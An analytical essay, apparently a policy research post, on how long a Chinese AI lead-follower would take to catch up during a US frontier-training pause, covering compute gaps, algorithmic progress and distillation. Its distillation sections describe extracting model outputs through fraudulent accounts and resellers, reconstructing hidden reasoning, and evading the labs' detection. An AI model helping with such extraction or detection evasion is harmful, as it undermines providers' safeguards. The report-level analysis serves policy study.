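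The lag shortened between late 2025 and July 2026, probably by two or three months. The British figures are good evidence for this because one organisation measured both periods and chose the 70 tasks to compare models over time. Epoch AI separately found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a reasonable proxy for China's lag. The capability gap seems to have shrunk too. On Epoch's index it was almost nine points in December 2025, and by scaling01's estimates it was five or six in July, even with Mythos Preview included.

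The autumn figures suggest a reversal, with the American lead probably larger than in July, but it's hard to tell by how much. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. It also cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. But Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and GLM-5.3 was not China's top-rated model. LiveBench, by contrast, had shown its narrowest gap of the year after September's DeepSeek release. The nine-month figure in the article's headline is a projection of what could happen if American defences against distillation work.

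OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in August, but the pauses were far too short for the November scores to show whether pausing sets the leader back. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's models improve by about 14 points a year on Epoch's index. At that rate, a complete stop of two weeks would set OpenAI back about half a point, which Epoch would treat as a tie, and OpenAI stopped only part of its training. Any delay also wouldn't show up in the scores until the affected models came out.

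In the same months, the American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Either change could have slowed the Chinese laboratories even without the American pauses, so the November gap does not show how much effect the pauses had. The scores are still evidence against the most alarming prediction, that any interruption would let China overtake at once. Researchers would need a much longer pause to detect a smaller loss. At OpenAI's recent pace, even a complete stop would have to last more than three months before the lost progress exceeded the margin of error on Kimi K3's July score.

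## What the follower gains from better algorithms

A follower can gain ground during a pause without new chips, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. In the example above, the leader trained its best model with 10²⁶ FLOP and the follower has enough compute for 10²⁵, so with today's methods the follower needs ten times the compute it has to match that model. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, then after one year the follower will need 3.3 times the compute it has, and after two years 1.1 times. It will be able to match the leader's model about a month later.

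The general formula is:

time in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly efficiency factor)

The compute ratio is the compute the follower would need with today's methods, divided by the compute it can use. The yearly efficiency factor is the factor by which the compute needed for the same model falls each year (3 in the example), and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to four published rates.

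| Yearly efficiency factor | Time to close a tenfold gap | Time to close a hundredfold gap | What remains of a tenfold gap after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.8-fold |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.1-fold |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5-fold |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.3-fold |

Even at the fastest of these rates, a six-month pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter would be too short for the follower to close a tenfold gap through better algorithms. The hundredfold column applies to the MIRI draft's low ceiling. If research continued and algorithms improved by a factor of 60 a year, the protection of about four years described earlier would shrink to little more than one year.

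The waiting time depends on the logarithm of the rate, so large disagreements about the rate produce smaller differences in the wait. The highest rate in the table is 20 times the lowest, but the waiting times differ by less than a factor of four. Errors matter more when the rate is low. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, a tenfold gap would take almost six years to close, and if they didn't improve, it would never close.

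The compute ratio also depends on more than how many chips each country has. The follower can lower it by putting a larger share of its chips into one training run or by extending that run. If the leader also has better methods, the effective ratio is higher than the ratio of raw compute. With methods twice as efficient, a tenfold gap would become twentyfold and, at a factor of 6 a year, the wait would grow from 15 months to 20.

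### Where the rates come from

The standard figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected more than 200 results on two standard language tests for models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, so a tenfold compute gap could take from 17 months to almost four years to close.

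This historical estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. It is probably too low for today's models because it leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training, which have contributed much of the progress since 2023. The method also treats all laboratories at a given date as equally efficient, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a criticism that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or much too low.

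Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give the factor of 6 as their central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind Epoch's capabilities index. They measured how much ability rises with compute alone by comparing models within three of Meta's Llama families, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods.

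Their range is wide, from 1 to 50, because the estimate depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. Two of the three families imply factors of 4 and 5, while the third, Llama 3.1, implies 20. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

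The same paper allows a second calculation that doesn't need the compute ratio. Leading models improved by 0.55 units a year on its scale, and better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year with training compute held constant. A follower with a frozen stock of chips would therefore advance at a little over half the frontier's normal pace. If the gap in ability equaled six months of normal frontier progress, the follower would need about 11 months to close it. The paper's range for progress at fixed compute, 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, puts the time needed between seven months and almost three years.

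The two highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which MIRI published in December 2025. The paper estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis' index, it draws a line through the models that successively set a record for the lowest compute. Compute falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

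Individual lines range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, so neither summary figure deserves much confidence. The paper's own estimate, which also considers other evidence, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and 200-fold. At 20-fold a year, a tenfold gap would take about nine months to close.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba illustrate such a rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute, and scored higher. It also wrote much longer answers, which made it more expensive to run than the older model. A follower short of chips might save compute on training this way and then use a good part of the savings to serve users.

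In the comments on the MIRI post, a critic objected that wasteful models could inflate the result. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched one of the scores about a week after xAI's Grok 3 reached it, with an estimated tenth of the compute, but training methods had not become ten times more efficient in that week. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which the critic also considered inefficient, and still got 16 for the median and 44 for the weighted average. The critic conceded that these two models did not drive the results.

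The critic also suggested estimating separate rates for catching up with efficient and inefficient developers, which seems right for judging a pause. A Chinese laboratory would have to match the best models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and outsiders have no good estimates of the compute behind many of those. But the disagreement about the number itself was small. The critic's own forecast for the following year implied that the compute needed to reach one score would fall about 13-fold, though the critic warned that this would overstate real progress, partly because developers tune newer models to the tests.

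Reviewing all these estimates, Epoch AI gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At that rate the follower would close a tenfold gap in a year. Epoch AI also doubts that most of this progress comes from algorithms in the strict sense. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency, but their designs are fairly similar. Better training data probably explains a large part of the gain, since developers now filter their text heavily and use AI models to write more of it. A pause that restricted research on algorithms but not on data might therefore slow the follower much less than its drafters expected.

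### Matching the leader and moving ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets a developer build a better model for the same money. Normally both effects operate at once, so by the time followers can afford the leader's old abilities, the leader has used the same improvements to reach new ones and stays ahead.

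A halt at the frontier blocks the performance effect for the leader, but followers still benefit from the access effect. Pilz and colleagues describe something similar for tasks that AI has almost mastered, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. The leader has almost no room to improve on these tasks, and others catch up. They discuss technical and practical limits, but a legal limit should have the same effect if it stops the leader and lets the follower train up to the leader's level. They also point out that the leader may still keep its customers, for instance because its models are built into products that people already use.

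A follower that knows which approaches worked may also reach an existing level of capability faster than the leader can reach a new one, especially if it uses stronger models to produce training data. MIRI's rates of 16 and 60 already include the benefit of such data, so adding a separate allowance for distillation would count it twice. The factor of 6 is a safer measure of what the follower could do through its own research, because Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude distilled models.

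A follower might not keep catching up quickly throughout a long pause, because once it had adopted all the leader's proven methods, it could advance only as fast as it made its own discoveries.

### When the leader's methods improve too

The formula assumes that the leader's best model stays the same. That would be true under a cap on ability, but not under a ceiling on training compute that left research legal. The leader could then keep training new models with 10²⁶ FLOP, each better than the last. The time to close the gap would become:

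time in years = ln(compute ratio) / (ln(follower's factor) − ln(leader's factor))

If the follower's methods improved sixfold a year and the leader's threefold, a tenfold gap would take 3.3 years to close, compared with 1.3 years if the leader's methods did not improve. If both improved at the same rate, the follower would need more chips to close the gap. If the leader's improved faster, the gap would widen during the pause.

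The leader has some advantages in research. Pilz and colleagues note that the companies with the most compute can also attract the best researchers, and that they increasingly keep their findings secret. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that such secrecy could substantially slow smaller developers' progress in catching up, though they would still catch up in the long run if some progress reached everyone. Catching up eventually may be little help to a follower if the pause lasts only a year or two.

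More compute also lets a laboratory run more experiments. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that some ideas look good in small models but disappoint in large ones. A laboratory that can't run large tests will waste effort on such ideas. The leader's AI models could add to this advantage by doing research themselves, a possibility that Pilz and colleagues raised in a 2023 footnote.

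Under a cap on ability, the leader's discoveries would not produce a stronger model during the pause. But if research stayed legal, the leader could save them and use them to pull ahead again as soon as the pause ended.

### Gains that need large training runs

All the estimates above treat an improvement as worth about the same at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing modern improvements from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. They also trained older designs at several sizes to see whether the difference grew with compute.

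One study could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scale between 2012 and 2023. At the scale of notable models in 2023, it estimates a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes that are worth more in larger training runs. The bigger one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from.

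This is bad news for a follower with a fixed stock of chips. Both countries have already switched to transformers, so the follower can't make that gain again. Much of the progress that earlier studies measured may also have come from using the same few inventions in ever larger runs. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency advantage of a series of increasingly large transformers grows by about 63 per cent a year when compared with the LSTM, but doesn't grow when compared with a plain transformer. The researchers warn that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow how fast algorithms improve.

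The usual assumption is that ability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so a follower can make up for a small T with a large A. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which ability equals min(A, T) × T. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. A follower in that position, with a tenth of the leader's compute, could never catch up through algorithms alone.

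The truth is probably well short of that extreme. The models in the Gundlach experiments had at most 29 million parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from training runs around 100,000 times smaller. The study also stops before the recent advances in reinforcement learning and did not test the effect of better data. Epoch AI points out that AI kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

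*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that work with the permitted amount of compute. A follower that has been under export controls for years may already be doing so.

### How much compute past discoveries took

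A follower also needs compute to find better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, July 2025) estimates how much. Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments. The totals show how many of the innovations would have fitted under various compute caps.

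| Cap on total compute for the experiments | Innovations under the cap | Share of the 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 14 | 39% |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 18 | 50% |
| 10²² FLOP | 24 | 67% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 81% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 | 100% |

Nine of the innovations took almost no computation. Most of these were ways to spread training over many chips. Researchers can check such methods with short tests, though the tests often need a large number of chips. Barnett also found that a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

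He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. All 36 innovations would have fitted under the MIRI draft's ceiling for a single training run, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research. He also concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough chips.

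Developing better algorithms is taking more compute, however. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the typical one will need 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028 and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress. A leading Chinese laboratory limited only by its present chips could still reach those levels, since DeepSeek-V3 alone took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

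The study probably understates the compute that research requires. Barnett counted what successful papers reported, which mostly leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. He also had no data on the innovations that American companies keep secret. But he notes that researchers short of compute would probably use it more carefully, for instance by running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones sooner.

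Barnett's results conflict less with those of Gundlach and colleagues than they first appear to. The transformer, by far the most valuable innovation in the Gundlach study, took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop, on a single machine with eight chips. Its full value appeared later, when companies trained much larger models with it. A shortage of chips may therefore do little to stop a follower from finding the next such idea, but could still limit what the follower gains from it.

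### When algorithms alone would erase the lead

Better algorithms alone would let the follower catch up only if the pause outlasts the formula's waiting time, the follower is free to do research and train models up to the leader's level, and the leader cannot use its own discoveries to build stronger models. Under those conditions, with a tenfold gap and Epoch AI's best guess that algorithms improve tenfold a year, the American lead in ability would disappear after 12 months, even if China gained no chips.

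The answer depends on each of these assumptions. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the tenfold gap would take 3.3 years to close. If American methods improved as fast as Chinese ones and American companies could still use them in new models, the gap would stay tenfold. An effective ban on research in both countries would also keep the gap open.

The rate at which algorithms improve is the least certain assumption. All the estimates come from years when the compute used for leading models was growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues cite figures of about fourfold a year for notable models. Nobody has yet observed how fast a country's algorithms improve when its supply of compute stops growing.

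## What the follower gains by learning from the leader

The more Chinese laboratories depend on learning from American ones, the less they should gain from a pause, because American laboratories would stop producing anything new to learn from. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If the comparison is right, China might not pass the United States even if the United States slowed down.

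### Copying a model through its answers

Suppose a Chinese developer wants its model to get better at programming. It writes many programming tasks, sends them to a stronger American model and saves the replies. If the American model uses software tools, the saved record also lists the files it opened, the edits it made and the tests it ran. The developer throws away the records in which the code failed, then trains its own model to reproduce the rest word by word. It usually then trains the model further with reinforcement learning on new tasks.

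It matters that imitation comes before reinforcement learning, because a model learns little from a problem it never solves. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the developer must run about 10,000 attempts to get one success. If imitation first raises the rate to one in 20, the developer needs about 20. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, also describes how a model that has imitated good solutions can solve more problems during reinforcement learning, and so learn from harder ones.

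Learning from the leader saves the follower a lot of compute. According to Hindustan Times, American companies use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that starts from the successful solutions can skip many of the failed attempts that came before them, and American chips produce the answers it learns from.

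CNAS also describes uses of the American model that don't involve imitating it. A developer can have it remove errors and duplicates from the developer's existing training data, or grade the work of the developer's own model. Some of this grading, such as judging whether a model has translated a whole program into another programming language without breaking anything, requires a very capable grader.

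The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek's work with its own models. A small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 per cent to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples written by the company's most powerful model, Hindustan Times reports. The experiment shows how well the technique can work, but it doesn't show what anyone took from an American company.

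Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, with students of different sizes, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
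| Second student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Third student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student does well on the easier mathematics test, but it scores less than half as high as the teacher in science. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad range of abilities. A follower therefore still needs enough chips to train and run a large model of its own.

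A teacher model can also be too far ahead of its student. *Import AI 400* (Clark, 2025) describes research on this "capacity gap." As the teacher improves, it becomes harder for the student to imitate, and eventually further improvements in the teacher stop helping.

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. In Epoch AI's comparison, student models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given science score, but at least hundreds of times less to reach a given score on MATH. Epoch distrusts such a large difference and looks for savings that hold across many abilities. For example, Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper bound on what distillation contributed. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks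 a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

### What Anthropic says Chinese companies took

Most public figures on copying from American models come from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot check them. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of exchanging more than 16 million messages with Claude through fraudulent accounts. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, mostly on multi-step programming tasks that used tools. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

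In September, Anthropic reported much larger numbers. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba collected 151 million of them, concentrating on software engineering and long tasks. The phone maker Xiaomi collected its customers' coding sessions.

The February campaigns probably collected enough data. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo 3, estimates that their 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion. But in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert calls the impact of the campaigns "very mixed". He writes that good data in one area can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but that most distillation is the fairly harmless work of cleaning and refining data the developer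 already has.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation "to secure our lead", according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. A 2026 memo from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that the February announcement was also an argument for restricting chip sales to China.

Evidence from Chinese documents leaves little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, but how much they gain from it is much less clear. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese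 papers on copying the step-by-step reasoning of leading models, including some on how to avoid detection.

In talks with the American Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, The Straits Times reports. The Chinese government has publicly promised "countermeasures" if the American government uses the accusations to contain Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Awkwardly for the American side, the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, to generate early training data for one of its own models, according to the same article.

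A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, but gave no public proof. According to the blogger ignacyr in *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, Moonshot replied that the two releases were only 37 days apart, too little time to train a leading model. That is a good answer to the claim that K3 was copied from Fable 5 from the ground up, but Moonshot could still have used Fable 5 for the last stage of training, or collected answers from older Claude models for months.

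### Thirteen months, less six and a half

The best-known estimate of how much distillation helps comes from the Institute for Progress. It starts from the institute's figure that 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead. That ratio already counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk. Using scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments, the institute estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which leaves a lag close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. 80,000 Hours states the result in terms of hardware, saying that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. The two versions agree, because if a sixteenfold advantage gives a 13-month lead, a fourfold one gives half that.

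A simple calculation also gives about 13 months. Suppose the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year and better methods make that compute three times as effective each year, so that effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A country with a sixteenth of the leader's compute then needs ln 16 / ln 12 years, or a little over 13 months, to reach the leader's current level. But threefold is the oldest and lowest of the rates of algorithmic progress discussed above, and at higher rates the same compute advantage gives a shorter lead.

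| Yearly gain from better methods | Lead from 16 times the compute | Left for distillation to explain, if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 13.4 months | 6.4 months |
| 6-fold | 10.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 10-fold | 9.0 months | 2.0 months |

The last row may be too low, because some of the evidence for the tenfold rate includes models that learned from stronger ones. The sixfold rate is less likely to have this problem, and using it lowers the estimated contribution of distillation to just over half the institute's figure.

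The seven-month lag may be wrong too. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. If the true lag is nine months, distillation needs to account for only the four-month difference between that and the 13-month compute lead. The sixteenfold ratio also compares all the laboratories' chips, and the compute used to train individual models may differ by less. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, though its figure for o1 is speculative. At the institute's rate, a tenfold advantage is worth about 11 months.

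On the other hand, the calculation may understate the gain from following, because it assumes that both countries have equally good methods even though Chinese laboratories learned some of theirs from American ones. If they had to find every method themselves, they could be well over 13 months behind. ChinaTalk also suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it.

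An estimate of 6.5 months is reasonable, but two or eight months would also fit the evidence. Eight months is roughly equivalent to a sixfold saving in compute. Hindustan Times puts the gap at three to six months, and Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that it could almost double without distillation.

Nobody can directly measure how much a Chinese model gains from copied data. An analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without that data, and CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, which are probably the easiest abilities to copy. But these abilities are also the most useful to sell, so a company short of chips might have concentrated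 on them anyway.

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag of Chinese models since early 2025 is a sign of copying, because a cycle of copying and release would keep them a constant few months behind. Epoch AI guesses that the ratio of American to Chinese compute has not changed much, which would explain the steady lag equally well.

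Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that distillation can improve models only so much, and that Chinese papers and technical reports contain real innovations that American researchers recognise. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they lock in new restrictions. These objections conflict with the institute's estimate less than their tone suggests, because even that estimate implies that Chinese laboratories with no distillation and a sixteenth of the compute would be only about a year behind.

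In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff to stop distilling other companies' models. Hindustan Times reports that he acknowledged stopping was making ByteDance fall behind, which is some indirect evidence that distillation helps. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack data, while large technology companies can draw on their other businesses and would suffer less from a cut-off. That explanation fits ByteDance but fits Alibaba poorly, since Alibaba is one of China's biggest technology companies and the target of Anthropic's largest distillation accusation.

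### The defences of autumn 2026

American companies have begun to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, run software that flags attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that users send back. Anthropic has also started charging for requests that Claude recognises as distillation and refuses, and the new measures might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic says early evidence indicates that distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent.

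Cutting the follower's data by 90 per cent need not cut what it learns by as much. The five companies in Anthropic's September report had been collecting about 36 million messages a month. They would still get 3.6 million a month after a 90 per cent cut, and 360,000 after a 99 per cent cut. At those rates, collecting 800,000 messages, the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, would take between about a week and a little over two months. A message is often less useful than one of DeepSeek's examples, especially with the reasoning removed, but the remaining data would not be negligible.

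Hiding a model's reasoning protects some abilities better than others. A copier who sees only the numerical answer to a mathematics problem learns very little. But ChinaTalk points out that when Claude writes software, the customer still sees each action it takes, because the tools for editing files and running tests mostly work on the customer's own machine. A Chinese laboratory can train on those actions, check the code by running it, and add its own reinforcement learning. Hiding the reasoning therefore gives the least protection to programming, the ability that matters most for automating AI research. Copiers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden reasoning. Researchers have trained a model to produce plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the results.

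Chinese users can also buy access to Claude through resellers they call transfer stations, which pass requests through foreign addresses. Some of these resellers sell their customers' conversations as training data. Anthropic sees what looks like an ordinary customer. If the customer reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic may see almost nothing, because Amazon promises not to share users' messages with the companies whose models it offers. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has acquired an ability, others can freely distil it from that developer's model, so a defence that stops four companies out of five may not protect much.

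Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the new measures, though they seem to be hindering copying for now. Tom's Hardware cites a report that hidden reasoning has become a problem for DeepSeek. A government planning a pause should still assume that copying will become slower and more expensive but won't stop unless the companies restrict access much more tightly.

### Papers, people, training data and theft

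Followers also learn how the leader built its models. Epoch AI gives two examples of how long this takes. When Google DeepMind unveiled AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90, with roughly half the training compute. The team built it without the details of AlphaFold 2's design, which DeepMind published on the same day that the academics published RoseTTAFold.

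The other example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Epoch has heard secondhand that Anthropic did so about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. Just knowing that an approach works can persuade competitors to put much more effort into it.

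Even so, Epoch AI doubts that this kind of copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A laboratory that understood the leader's new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) still spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy the results. A pause would remove one of these obstacles, because the follower would not fall further behind during the three months of training if the leader had stopped.

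American laboratories also learn from Chinese ones. They read DeepSeek's papers, which introduced widely admired ways to save compute, and they can study Chinese open models in detail. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on these models. Since the best American models are closed and most Chinese ones are open, much of the knowledge that spreads through open models goes to the United States.

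Researchers also move in both directions. Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. But 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's researchers are staying home, and Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* warns that the Trump administration could squander the lead by driving Chinese talent out. A long American halt on capability research might unintentionally drive talent out too, if it left specialists with no work in their field while Chinese laboratories were still hiring.

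A follower that buys its training data months after the leader also saves money. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price for its data. That laboratory gets the same training result and can spend the savings on something else. Waiting would normally leave it behind, but during a pause the leader has to wait too.

Theft could matter more than all of these. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission, traces Chinese cyber-espionage against American targets back more than twenty years, including Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from large technology companies in 2009. A thief who obtained a model's weights would have the model itself and would not need to imitate it or train one. A stolen model is normally out of date within months, but during a pause at the frontier it would remain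 the best in the world, so it would be more valuable to steal. The thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale.

### After the leader stops

The water-skier comparison is misleading about the first months of a pause. A follower that is seven months behind has not yet matched the last seven months of American models. If the leader stopped today, the follower could still learn from all the public ones. Distillation would therefore help it for most of the way to the leader's level.

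Distillation could roughly halve the time a follower needs to catch up. With a fixed stock of chips and methods that improve sixfold a year, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would need about 19 months to match the leader's last model. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of four, as the Institute for Progress estimates, the follower would need about nine months. Extra chips would shorten both times.

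As the follower caught up, it would learn less each time it copied the leader's model. If the leader's model can solve 900 of 1,000 tasks and the follower's can solve 600 of those 900, the follower can learn from 300 new solutions. Once its model solves 850, only 50 are left, and these are probably the hardest to imitate. Once it solves all 900, the leader's answers can't help with the remaining 100 tasks, because the leader's model can't solve them either. How long the lead would last depends partly on how quickly this would slow the follower.

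Chinese executives worry about this. Zhang told ByteDance's staff that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to truly surpass the leader that way. AI Under Heaven recounts that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate. To pass a leader that had paused, a Chinese laboratory would need its own large-scale reinforcement learning, with the practice tasks and software to support it. Laboratories that saved money by copying may have built less of this. ByteDance, which chose to fall behind to build its own, might be better placed in a long American pause than rivals that look stronger today.

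The follower could also use the leader's last model for more than imitation. A Chinese engineer with access to Claude can use it to write training software, plan experiments or grade another model's work. This could speed up the search for a better model, even though Claude's answers would not contain the method for building one. If the American government stopped training at home but left this access open, it would give Chinese developers research help as well as answers to imitate.

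Withholding new models has a different effect from stopping their development. ChinaTalk reasons that if distillation and similar help are worth six months to China, and American laboratories keep each model private for an additional six months, Chinese laboratories lose about six months of fresh material and the real gap may hardly change. During a pause, too, copying could take the follower only as far as the last public model. It would have to match any unreleased model on its own, unless someone stole the weights.

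A ban on publishing research would do little to stop distillation, which relies on a model's answers, and companies sell those rather than publish them. If the ban applied to both countries, American laboratories would also lose the technical reports that Chinese laboratories release with their open models. The ban would help the American lead most if it also kept research from spreading less formally, such as through conversations between researchers and job changes.

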